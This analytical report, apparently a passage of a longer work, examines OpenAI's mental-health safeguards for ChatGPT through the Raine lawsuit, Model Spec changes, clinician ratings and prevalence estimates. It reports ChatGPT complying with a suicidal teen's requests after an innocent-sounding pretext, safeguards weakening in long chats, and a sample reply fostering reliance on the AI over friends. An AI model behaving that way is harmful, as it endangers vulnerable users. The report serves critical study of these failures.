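In the post, OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5 cut non-ideal responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give either model's rate. A cut of that size could mean a fall from 40 in every 100 replies to just under 30, or from four to just under three. OpenAI also did not say what made a reply non-ideal or how many conversations it had examined. It gave no number for its other claim, of "meaningful improvements" in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

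OpenAI said it was working on improvements in emotional reliance, mental-health emergencies and sycophancy. Work on both of the hazards it added in October had therefore begun by the day the Raines sued, which matters for judging what the lawsuit changed.

### The amended complaint

The family filed the *Raine v. OpenAI first amended complaint* on 22 October, with a new accusation. It now argued that OpenAI had deliberately removed a rule that would have protected Adam. According to the family's lawyers, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME, this changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The new argument rests on three versions of OpenAI's published rules for its models:

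| Version | Instruction on self-harm |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 guidelines | refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | do not encourage or enable self-harm, take extra care, try to prevent imminent harm, and never "change or quit the conversation" |

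The February version also removed self-harm from the heading for disallowed content, which covered, for example, sexual material involving minors. The lawyers argue that OpenAI dismantled a safeguard in two steps to keep people talking.

The lawyers' reading of the first version is open to question. The 2022 text tells the model to refuse certain content, but the lawyers say it barred any discussion of suicide. The text covers a request for encouragement to self-harm, but may not cover a message from someone who says they feel hopeless. OpenAI's account of its training is also hard to reconcile with the lawyers' chronology, because OpenAI dates the move to supportive language to early 2023, more than a year before the May 2024 Model Spec. However, training can change before or after the published rules do.

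The instruction never to quit is nevertheless hard to defend as an absolute rule. Refusing to talk could leave someone in crisis with nowhere to turn, so there is a good reason to continue. But a model could decline to discuss suicide methods, say it is not a person and direct the user to help without ending the conversation. Clinicians recommended something similar in an open letter of 17 September, which the lawyers cite. OpenAI's written rules did not tell the model what to do when weeks of conversation were making matters worse.

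*News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary by the lawyers, gives new figures for Adam's use. In January he had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6% contained self-harm language. These figures rose to 200 a day and 11% by March, and to 300 a day and 17% in April. The lawyers attribute the increase to the February revision. The figures do not show a break at that date, because they omit the days just before and after it. Adam's use was already growing, and a person whose illness is getting worse may well write more, and more darkly, whatever the rules are.

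In its amended complaint, the family cites OpenAI's admission of 26 August as proof that the company had hidden a dangerous flaw, but also calls OpenAI's account of degrading safeguards a "distraction" from the removal of the rule. The family's lawyers add that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The original complaint describes another exchange in which ChatGPT first offered crisis resources, then complied as soon as Adam gave an innocent reason for asking. Neither kind of failure requires a long conversation, so making safeguards last longer would not by itself fix either one.

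### OpenAI's defence and the family's reply

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, along with unauthorised, unintended and unforeseeable use, had caused or contributed to his death (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Under the company's terms, users must not ask for advice about self-harm or rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

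The company also pointed to Adam's history. He had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he trusted had ignored his pleas for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

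In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (25 November 2025), OpenAI said that the family's excerpts needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In an update on 17 December, it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and objected that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes a longer statement in which the family's side said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

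The misuse argument is weak on foreseeability. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for more than two years to respond to people who express suicidal intent, so it plainly expected such messages whatever its terms forbade. Adam's history is a more serious point, and the family's own complaint quotes his remark about being 11. A jury may conclude from that history that ChatGPT was not the sole cause. But the family has to prove only that the product was a substantial factor, and his history does not refute the claim that ChatGPT made a vulnerable boy's situation worse.

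The 100 referrals could support either side. The complaint concedes that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but 100 is a modest number over seven months of heavy use. Their timing would be better evidence than their total. If most came early and few came in April, they would illustrate the weakening of safeguards in long conversations that OpenAI had described in August. Only the full transcripts can show when the referrals came.

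### Whether the lawsuit caused the October change

It is easy to connect the lawsuit with the tests that OpenAI announced two months later. Thubron, for instance, writes that OpenAI made several changes "as a result of the lawsuit", without giving evidence for the link. The order of events allows for an influence but also shows how much came first:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 2024 | OpenAI names emotional reliance as a possible risk of GPT-4o |
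| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI admits GPT-4o's lapses and reports work with physicians on scoring guides |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI promises benchmarks for emotional dependency and mental distress |
| 26 August 2025 | the Raines sue, and OpenAI publishes its post |
| 3 October 2025 | date of the October GPT-5 |
| 22 October 2025 | the Raines file their amended complaint |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI announces the new standard tests |
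| November 2025 | families file seven more suits against OpenAI in California |
| around December 2025 | two suits follow over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother |

Every other suit in the table was filed after 27 October, so none of them can have caused the change, including those that a California court later combined with the Raines' suit in a single proceeding. The amended complaint probably did not cause it either, because OpenAI dated its improved model to 19 days before that complaint.

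The original Raine complaint is therefore the only known suit against OpenAI that could have had an effect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first of its kind against the company. OpenAI could see the legal danger before anyone sued it, because Character.AI, another chatbot company, had faced a similar suit since the previous autumn, and a judge had let most of that family's claims proceed.

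Incidents can also influence a company before they reach a court. Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, months before lawsuits over their deaths alleged that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. On 26 August, OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases", so it had more than one in mind.

The Raine case overlaps with only part of the October change. It concerns suicide, which OpenAI's standard tests already covered, and dependence, which they did not. The original complaint does not involve psychosis or mania. The family demanded age checks, parental controls, automatic endings to conversations about suicide, warnings and outside audits. They criticised OpenAI's testing before release but did not demand a new pre-release test.

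The lawsuit probably affected the timing. OpenAI said the recent cases had led it to speak sooner than planned. On the day the family sued, it admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, which supports the family's claim that legal pressure prompted the admission. That pressure may also have led OpenAI to give the new tests higher priority. It had named emotional reliance as a hazard a year earlier without testing for it, then added a test within two months of being sued. But it had promised the benchmarks 19 days before the suit, and they could have arrived in October anyway. OpenAI's internal schedules from before and after 26 August would show whether the date moved, and the family's lawyers can ask for them in court.

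## How OpenAI defined the three hazards

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published the benchmarks it had promised in August. The accompanying blog post, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), explains how the company decided what to look for. A test of this kind must define which conversations count as sensitive and which replies count as acceptable.

### The five steps and the taxonomies

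OpenAI describes a process with five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, data from real conversations and research with users.
3. Validate the definitions and policies by asking outside mental-health and safety experts to review them.
4. Mitigate the risks through further post-training and changes to the product.
5. Keep measuring, check that the changes improved safety, and adjust where needed.

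This process is close to what a maker of infusion pumps would do after an overdose, except at the end. In the fifth step, OpenAI checks the results and adjusts, but it does not commit at any step to holding back a release if the results are bad. OpenAI also begins measuring before outside experts review its definitions. That order makes sense while the company is still learning what these conversations look like, but the earliest figures therefore rest on OpenAI's own judgement.

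During this process, OpenAI writes and refines detailed guides that it calls taxonomies. Each taxonomy describes the properties of one kind of sensitive conversation, along with ideal and undesired replies. OpenAI can use the properties to search live traffic for such conversations and estimate how many users have them, and it can use the descriptions of replies to grade what the model wrote.

OpenAI uses the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance before and after deployment. This keeps training and testing consistent, but an error in a taxonomy can affect both. If a taxonomy treated a referral to a therapist as the ideal reply to any mention of sadness, training would make the model refer everyone who mentioned sadness, and its score would rise. Clinicians who rated the replies might notice the error if they used their own judgement instead of simply applying the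 taxonomy, but OpenAI does not say whether they did.

The company has not published the taxonomies. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, includes one of its own, which gives an idea of what such a guide can look like. Under emotional overreliance it lists behaviours with a short code, a definition and an invented example for each:

- treating the AI as a genuine companion ("You're not just an app to me")
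- relying on it for comfort or closeness
- giving it authority over one's feelings or serious personal decisions
- showing moods that visibly follow its tone
- coming back repeatedly despite trying to stop or knowing that the use does harm

The first item could apply to many contented users, while the last is much closer to what most people would call a problem. A guide used to produce a count has to specify which of these is enough to be counted.

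### Where OpenAI drew the boundaries

The mental health taxonomy covers signs of psychosis and mania, and what OpenAI calls less severe signals, such as isolated delusions. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps regardless of the evidence. An isolated delusion presumably occurs without other signs of psychosis, such as hallucinations. A man who works and sleeps normally but is certain that his neighbour can hear his thoughts would probably be an example.

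Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) reports that OpenAI can also take a person's overall chat history into account. For example, the company might suspect a delusion when a user announces a Nobel-worthy breakthrough but has never talked about science in earlier chats.

OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because it considers them relatively common among mental-health emergencies, and because their symptoms tend to be intense and serious. It also considered depression, but decided that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form. The clinicians it consulted endorsed these priorities.

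That choice leaves out a lot of suffering. Someone who has barely left bed for three weeks and feels worthless, but has no thoughts of suicide, does not obviously belong in any of the three areas. Panic attacks and addiction are also outside them, unless they occur with one of the listed signs. In the addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI misleadingly calls the new test set "mental health", but it contains only situations with signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania.

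For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI extended a category that it had worked on for years. It now also looks for "aggregate signs" of an interest in suicide, which seems to mean signs that are weak individually but significant together. To estimate how common such conversations are, it counted users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and messages that contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A person who hints once at not wanting to wake up could therefore add to the message count but not the user count.

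The third taxonomy separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns of use. OpenAI's example of a concerning pattern is a user who seems attached to the model alone, and whose relationships, health or duties suffer as a result. A woman who talks to ChatGPT every evening while her husband is at sea, and calls it a friend, would count as healthy. If she started turning down invitations and missing shifts to keep talking, her use would count as concerning. OpenAI says less about why it chose this area, but refers to its earlier research on emotional use and its longstanding aim that the model should support people's relationships with each other.

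### The rules in the Model Spec

OpenAI updated its *Model Spec* (2025) on the same day. The document gives every instruction a level of authority. Root-level rules have the most authority, and nobody can override them in a conversation, not even companies that build products on OpenAI's models. Guidelines have the least, and the model may set them aside on a hint from the context. For example, it may set aside the guideline against swearing when a user asks it to talk like a realistic pirate.

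One change widened an existing root-level rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule under the heading "Do not encourage self-harm". The heading in the October version adds delusions and mania. The model should now acknowledge what the user feels, but it must not endorse or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause distress. It should also respond to indirect signs of suicidal risk, such as a user saying that everyone would be better off without them.

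OpenAI illustrates the rule on delusions with a user who believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts. If he mentions this calmly, the model may respond with curiosity. It can point out that minds sometimes find patterns in coincidences, and ask whether he has ever thought of something that the newscasters did not mention. If the belief is causing him stress and he asks why they are targeting him, the model should say that it cannot explain that, suggest a clinician or someone he trusts, and give crisis contacts. OpenAI marks the curious reply as having "minor issues" in this second case because it does not address his distress. Agreeing with the belief is a violation in both cases.

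In the example for mania, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The model should acknowledge the user's energy, recommend rest and encourage them to talk to a professional or a loved one. Listing the flights with enthusiasm is a violation, although it would be the right answer in most conversations.

The other change is a new root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It requires the model to support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees it as a companion, and forbids any kind of relationship that undermines the person's capacity or desire for human contact. The model should help people reach their own decisions, for instance about a break-up, and it may not start flirting or push for more emotional closeness. In one example, a user says that friends never understand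 him and that he may stop talking to them. One reply that breaks the rules agrees and points him towards "what you already have here with me".

Both changes govern the model's behaviour, so they apply even before a user shows any sign of reliance. For example, a model breaks the rule if it tells a first-time user that he is special to it.

In the October text, OpenAI kept the instruction that the model "should never change or quit the conversation", which appears in a lower-ranking section on mental-health discussions. The Raine family had built much of their amended complaint on that instruction five days earlier. OpenAI also concedes in the document that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the text is a more reliable guide to what the company intends than to what ChatGPT does.

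### Two sample replies

In its October post, OpenAI printed two replies to show what it was teaching the model to do. In the first example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. That remark alone does not cross the boundary for emotional reliance, because it mentions no harm to the user's relationships or duties, but the model responds to the risk anyway. It thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those people, and points out that people can surprise and challenge the user. Then it asks what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people.

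Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his boyfriend works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, objected to that last question. In *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, he wrote that the model was trying to prolong the conversation by asking for a compliment. The answer might reveal a fear of being judged, which the model could then help with, but asking whom the user would like to see more often would open the same subject without inviting praise. The reply also includes a promise to be there "anytime", and constant availability is one reason chatbots are easy to depend on.

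The second reply comes after many earlier messages and answers a frightened user who believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously, then states flatly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It disputes only this dangerous part of the belief and allows that what the user saw in the sky may still feel unexplained. It then offers grounding exercises, such as naming five visible things and breathing slowly, and suggests a professional, a friend or a doctor, along with a crisis line.

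This reply does what the taxonomy and the Spec require. The model shows empathy, withholds agreement, points to human help and follows the Spec's ban on naming an illness. But the requirements leave much to judgement. The model attributes the experience to stress and anxiety, which may calm the person but may also make a possible psychotic episode sound less urgent than it is. The reply is also long, with several headings and lists, for someone who has just written "help me help me". A reviewer could approve of every sentence and still want the advice to see a doctor to come first.

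### What the clinicians did

To write and check such material, OpenAI drew on what it calls its Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, supported this work over a few months. They did one or more of four things:

- wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health
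- produced clinical analyses of the model's responses
- rated the safety of responses from different models
- gave general guidance on OpenAI's approach

The clinicians helped in "one or more" ways, so some of the 170 may only have given general feedback. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 responses and found fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI does not say how many clinicians rated each response, or whether those who wrote ideal replies also rated the model's responses. It also worked with the network to create the tests it uses internally before a release, much as it had for HealthBench, its earlier benchmark for medical conversations.

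### How far the clinicians agreed

OpenAI reports that the raters agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable or undesirable, and it describes their reliability as "fair". Interpreting that rating requires accounting for how often raters would agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two clinicians rate 100 replies and agree on 74, and each calls half the replies undesirable. If they picked those halves at random, both would choose "undesirable" for about 25 replies and "desirable" for another 25, so they would agree on about 50. The clinicians agreed on 24 more than that, out of a possible 50 more, so kappa is 24 divided by 50, or 0.48.

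Now suppose that each clinician calls only a fifth of the replies undesirable. They would agree by chance on 68% of replies, with both calling 4% undesirable (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% desirable (0.8 × 0.8). The same 74% agreement is now only 6 points above chance, out of a possible 32, and kappa falls to about 0.19. The table shows the same calculation across OpenAI's range.

| Raw agreement | Kappa if half of replies are judged undesirable | Kappa if a fifth are |
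| --- | --- | --- |
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

OpenAI gives neither a kappa nor the share of replies that its raters judged undesirable, so outsiders can't tell where its clinicians' agreement falls. It calls the agreement "fair", which on a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. With 74% agreement, that would imply that the raters gave the less common rating to somewhere between a fifth and a third of the replies. Some researchers use a stricter scale on which "fair" begins at 0.40.

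The effect also appears in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a published study of harmful replies by AI counsellors. An automated grader agreed with human experts on 78–87% of 100 dialogues, which is higher than OpenAI's range, but the kappa values were only 0.33 to 0.39.

Other researchers have found both more and less agreement among clinicians. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses on eight factors. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect. They agreed least about suicide and self-harm and most about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In interviews, they expressed different views of what a good answer does, including how directive a model should be with someone at risk. Hiring more raters would not remove this disagreement, because averaging their scores would only blend two philosophies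 of care.

At the other end, *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test on which agreement between clinicians reached 0.77 after correction for chance. OpenAI's 77% has no such correction, so the two figures are not comparable. The clinicians had calibrated their ratings beforehand and judged simulated conversations, and the test's designers had narrowed its questions over time. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for replies to users with psychosis, and the human raters reached substantial agreement. The paper leaves the use of specialists as raters to future work, so the result may show mainly that the criteria were easy to apply.

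Clinicians seem to agree well on narrow questions, such as whether a reply mentioned emergency help, and poorly on whether the reply was good. OpenAI asked something closer to the second question. It could get higher agreement by narrowing the question, but might then miss faults like the closing question that Newton disliked. OpenAI says that experts sometimes disagree about complex topics, and that measuring the variation helps it see where professional opinions differ. That is reasonable, but it limits what any score can mean. When two competent psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply is compliant, a grader's mark can match only one of their judgments.

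### Objections to the definitions

The boundary between healthy and unhealthy use is the hardest to defend. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026), a neurodivergent user describes using ChatGPT to put scattered thoughts in order and learn to express them to other people. "It's comforting to remove that mask sometimes," they write. They acknowledge depending on ChatGPT but defend it as relief after a life without support. By OpenAI's definition this may well be healthy engagement, since the user says it helps them communicate with others. But they would also be very vulnerable if an update changed the model, as many users were when GPT-4o disappeared.

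A second difficulty is that damage to someone's work or friendships mostly happens outside the chat, so a classifier will miss someone who never writes about the friends they have stopped seeing. OpenAI's published estimate is also worded more loosely than its definition, since it counts users who show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" and does not mention harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, puts attachment on a separate scale from dependency. Under its criteria, affectionate language, calling the AI a friend, and conversations of 100 messages do not count as dependency without other evidence.

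The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's figure as evidence that some users have, or risk developing, pathological emotional dependence. The report defines such dependence by intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception, but OpenAI's figure does not show that the users it counts have any of these.

Cultural differences raise another problem. Psychiatrists do not normally call a belief a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's culture or religion. A widow who says her late husband visits her at night may be grieving in a way that is normal in her village. OpenAI's phrase "ungrounded belief" does not include this exception, although the added condition about distress would protect many people like her. Views on family also differ, and advice to confide in relatives can be dangerous for a gay teenager whose parents would throw him out. OpenAI says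 it uses its network, which covers 60 countries, to represent global views. But it has not published how clinicians from different countries rated the same replies, so readers cannot tell whether their differences influenced the rules or were averaged out.

Adults may also resent the supervision. OpenAI writes in the Spec that it prefers guidelines, which users can easily override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Yet it placed both October rules at root level, where users cannot override them. An adult who wants a jealous, possessive partner cannot get OpenAI's models to play one if the act would undermine their desire for human company. The traveller to Iceland may just be excited and sleeping badly.

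The best argument for the stricter level is that a person in a manic episode or a delusion is poorly placed to decide whether the safeguard should apply. Users who could switch it off would be most likely to do so when they most needed it. This argument is strong for psychosis and mania but weaker for attachment, where many people know what they are doing. OpenAI's rule on attachment is accordingly milder than its heading suggests. In the approved reply to a user who confesses romantic feelings, ChatGPT says this is okay as long as the feelings do not affect real relationships or make the person withdraw from what matters.

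That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended plans to loosen restrictions for adults, including on erotica, writing that "we are not the elected moral police of the world," according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Spec in December 2025, and in August 2026 clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for them. Stricter rules for teenagers partly address the complaint about paternalism, but they don't help adults who fall ill.

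All of these disputes would be easier to settle if OpenAI published the taxonomies. Wired noted that the company had not disclosed exactly how it identifies users in distress, and that it had designed its own benchmarks. The Model Spec contains rules and about a dozen relevant examples, but no list of signs and no threshold for counting a user. OpenAI says in the Spec that some of its detailed policies could reveal dangerous information. That is a good reason to withhold guidance on weapons, and perhaps parts of the guidance on self-harm, but a definition of unhealthy attachment seems unlikely to be dangerous.

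Secrecy also makes the figures difficult to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its taxonomies. If it reclassified borderline cases, the estimated number of affected users would change even if people used ChatGPT exactly as before, and outsiders could not tell whether the definitions or people's behavior had changed.

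## How OpenAI estimated the number of users affected

OpenAI used its taxonomies to search real ChatGPT conversations and estimate how many users and messages showed each kind of sign. Its post of 27 October 2025 gave the results only as percentages. The table adds the number of people each percentage represents, based on the 800 million weekly users Sam Altman had announced shortly before.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
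| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| possible signs of mental-health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | not published |
| explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent | not published | not published | 0.05% |
| potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

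OpenAI called conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare", while Platformer found the totals "disturbingly large in absolute terms". Both descriptions are fair. The 0.07% figure is rounded, so it could mean anything from 0.065% to 0.075%, or 520,000 to 600,000 people, and the other sources of error are much larger.

### What the percentages count

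OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three groups together counts some people more than once. Someone who tells ChatGPT that it is their only friend and that they intend to end their life would probably count twice. The number of distinct people is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million, if they do not overlap at all.

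Each share also covers a single week, and the yearly share depends on how many weeks affected users show signs. If the same 0.15% of users talked about suicidal plans every week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but it would reach 7.8% if a completely different 0.15% did so each week. If affected users did so in four weeks of the year on average, it would be about 2%. OpenAI could work out the yearly share from its own records, but it published only the weekly figure.

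Gizmodo also converted the message shares into counts, using OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion messages a week. That gives 1.8 million messages with signs of psychosis or mania, or about three for each of the 560,000 users. OpenAI rounded the share to 0.01%, so the average could be anywhere from about two to five. OpenAI probably counted many of these users because of one or two messages, unless it flagged them for a pattern that appears only across several messages.

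Other users write far more. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had turned delusional. They exchanged some 391,000 messages, an average of about 20,000 each. Researchers chose these people because of what had happened to them, so the sample cannot show how common such cases are. But it does show how much use can vary among the people OpenAI counts. The weekly total treats someone with 20,000 messages about faster-than-light travel the same as someone who sent a single strange message.

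### Why a sign is not a diagnosis

OpenAI qualified its figures with words such as "possible" and "potentially", and did not claim to have diagnosed anyone. A psychiatrist who suspects mania asks how long the mood has lasted, how the person is sleeping, and whether drugs or another illness might explain it, but OpenAI's system has only the text of the chats.

That text can mislead in both directions. A novelist drafting a suicidal character's diary may write the same sentences as a person in danger. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, decides when to show a banner with helplines by using a classifier that flags fictional scenarios about suicide and self-harm as well as possible suicidal thoughts. An unnecessary banner does little harm, so it makes sense to flag too much, but the same classifier would be a poor tool for counting people at risk. OpenAI has not said how its own count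 treats fiction. The count would also miss a man in a manic episode who uses ChatGPT only to fix spreadsheet formulas.

### How errors distort a count of rare events

Any system that flags conversations will miss some real cases and flag some harmless ones. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to trade recall, the share of real cases the system finds, against precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Loosening the system catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms, and the company says it has to tolerate some of these to get useful recall.

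When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false alarm rate is low. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test detects every sick person and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people. Among a million people, it would flag the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy, so about 99% of its positive results would be wrong.

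Epidemiologists can correct a count for such errors if they know two rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom the test correctly leaves alone. The people a system flags consist of the affected people it finds and the unaffected people it flags by mistake, so:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the standard correction:

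true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI did not publish the system's sensitivity or specificity, so the error rates in this example are invented. Of a million weekly users, the system would flag 700 (0.07%) for psychosis or mania. Its assumed sensitivity is 80%, meaning that it finds 80% of the real cases.

With a specificity of 99.95%, the system wrongly flags five in every 10,000 unaffected users, or about 500 people, so about 200 of the 700 flagged users are real cases. Those 200 are 80% of the true number, which is about 250, or 0.025% of users. With a specificity of 99.99%, about 100 of the 700 are false alarms and 600 are real cases, so the true number is about 750, or 0.075%.

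| Invented specificity | True share if sensitivity is 50% | True share if sensitivity is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.95% | 0.040% | 0.025% |
| 99.99% | 0.120% | 0.075% |
| 100% | 0.140% | 0.088% |

For 800 million users, these results range from zero to 1.1 million people. The top row is unrealistic because it would mean that every flag was a false alarm, and doctors have documented real cases. But all four specificities would be excellent for an ordinary medical test, and a difference of 0.04 percentage points between two of them triples the estimate.

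The published figure may not be too high, because missed cases lower it. At 80% sensitivity, false alarms and missed cases cancel out when specificity is about 99.986%, or about one false alarm for every 7,000 unaffected users. False alarms distort the figure for suicidal planning proportionally less because that sign is more common. At the same sensitivity, a flagged share of 0.15% corrects to 0.125% if specificity is 99.95% and to 0.175% if it is 99.99%.

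Specificity that high is hard to achieve when classifying users rather than single conversations, because each conversation is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the system wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000. For a user with 20 conversations a week, the chance of a false alarm that week is about one in 5,000, so specificity is 99.98%. For a user with 100 conversations, it falls to 99.9%. Heavy users would seem to be ill more often simply because they have more conversations, which could make heavy use and illness appear linked even if they weren't.

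It is also unclear whether OpenAI's percentages are the raw shares its system flagged or shares already corrected for its errors. The company could estimate precision fairly easily by having clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to check. In the example with 750 real cases per million users, the system misses 150, so reviewers would have to read the chats of about 6,700 unflagged users to find one missed case.

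OpenAI did not publish its system's precision, the size or dates of its sample, or a margin of error. The missing margin of sampling error is probably the least important omission, since OpenAI can run its system on a great many users. In a random sample of 100,000 users, chance alone could move an estimate of 0.07% to about 0.05% or 0.09%, but in a sample of ten million it would hardly change the estimate. A larger sample would not reduce the rate of false alarms or missed cases.

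### Comparison with the general population

The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia and about one in 200 has bipolar disorder, which causes manic episodes. Together, that is roughly 0.8% of people, about 12 times OpenAI's figure of 0.07%.

This does not mean that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy, because the population figures include people whose treatment works and who have not had an episode for years, while OpenAI counted signs of an emergency in a single week. If ChatGPT's users have these illnesses as often as everyone else does, and one in 12 of those affected both has an episode in a given week and writes about it to the chatbot, the illnesses alone would produce about 0.07%. Nobody has measured that proportion, and if it is one in 50, the illnesses would explain only about a quarter of the 0.07%.

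For suicidal thoughts, Platformer cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, which reports that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two figures measure different things. The American figure covers all serious thoughts of suicide in one age group over a year. OpenAI's covers users of many ages and countries over a week, and counts only explicit signs of planning or intent in what they typed. Even if a different 0.15% of users showed these signs every week, the yearly total would be 7.8%, which is still below the American figure. But many people who think about suicide never make a plan, and many who do would not tell a chatbot.

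### Estimates by other researchers

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the closest counterpart to OpenAI's analysis. It used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic collected over one week in December 2025. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 (0.08%) showed severe potential for what the researchers call reality distortion. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, a category that includes major life disruptions as well as acute crises.

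The first rate matches OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, while the researchers counted conversations in which Claude's involvement could lead someone to false beliefs, whether or not that person was ill. A conversation could count if Claude endorsed a conspiracy theory to a healthy user, but might not if Claude replied carefully to a delusional one. The Decoder used the rates to estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day had severe reality-distortion potential, which implies a total of about 100 million conversations a day.

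*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, published by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026, uses medical records instead of chats. It covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched the patients' notes for words related to AI, kept patients with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read their notes to see what part the chatbot had played. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, whose use of a chatbot had worsened their psychosis.

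The researchers write that this estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, but it is hard to see how. The hospital's share of patients is closest to OpenAI's share of messages, not its share of users. The hospital also counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users in one week. The hospital's patients were already in mental health care, which should raise the rate, but a case counted only if a clinician learned about the patient's chatbot use and wrote it down, which should lower the rate a great deal. Bergson and colleagues list this kind of bias among their study's limits.

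Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to extend OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every chatbot in the United States. They estimated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and applied the same percentage throughout. This gave about 4 million conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025.

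The threefold rise comes entirely from growth in users, because the researchers held the share constant. Their result would not reflect a change in how often users talked about suicide. They also assumed that OpenAI's share applies to other chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers. They had little choice, since Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026.

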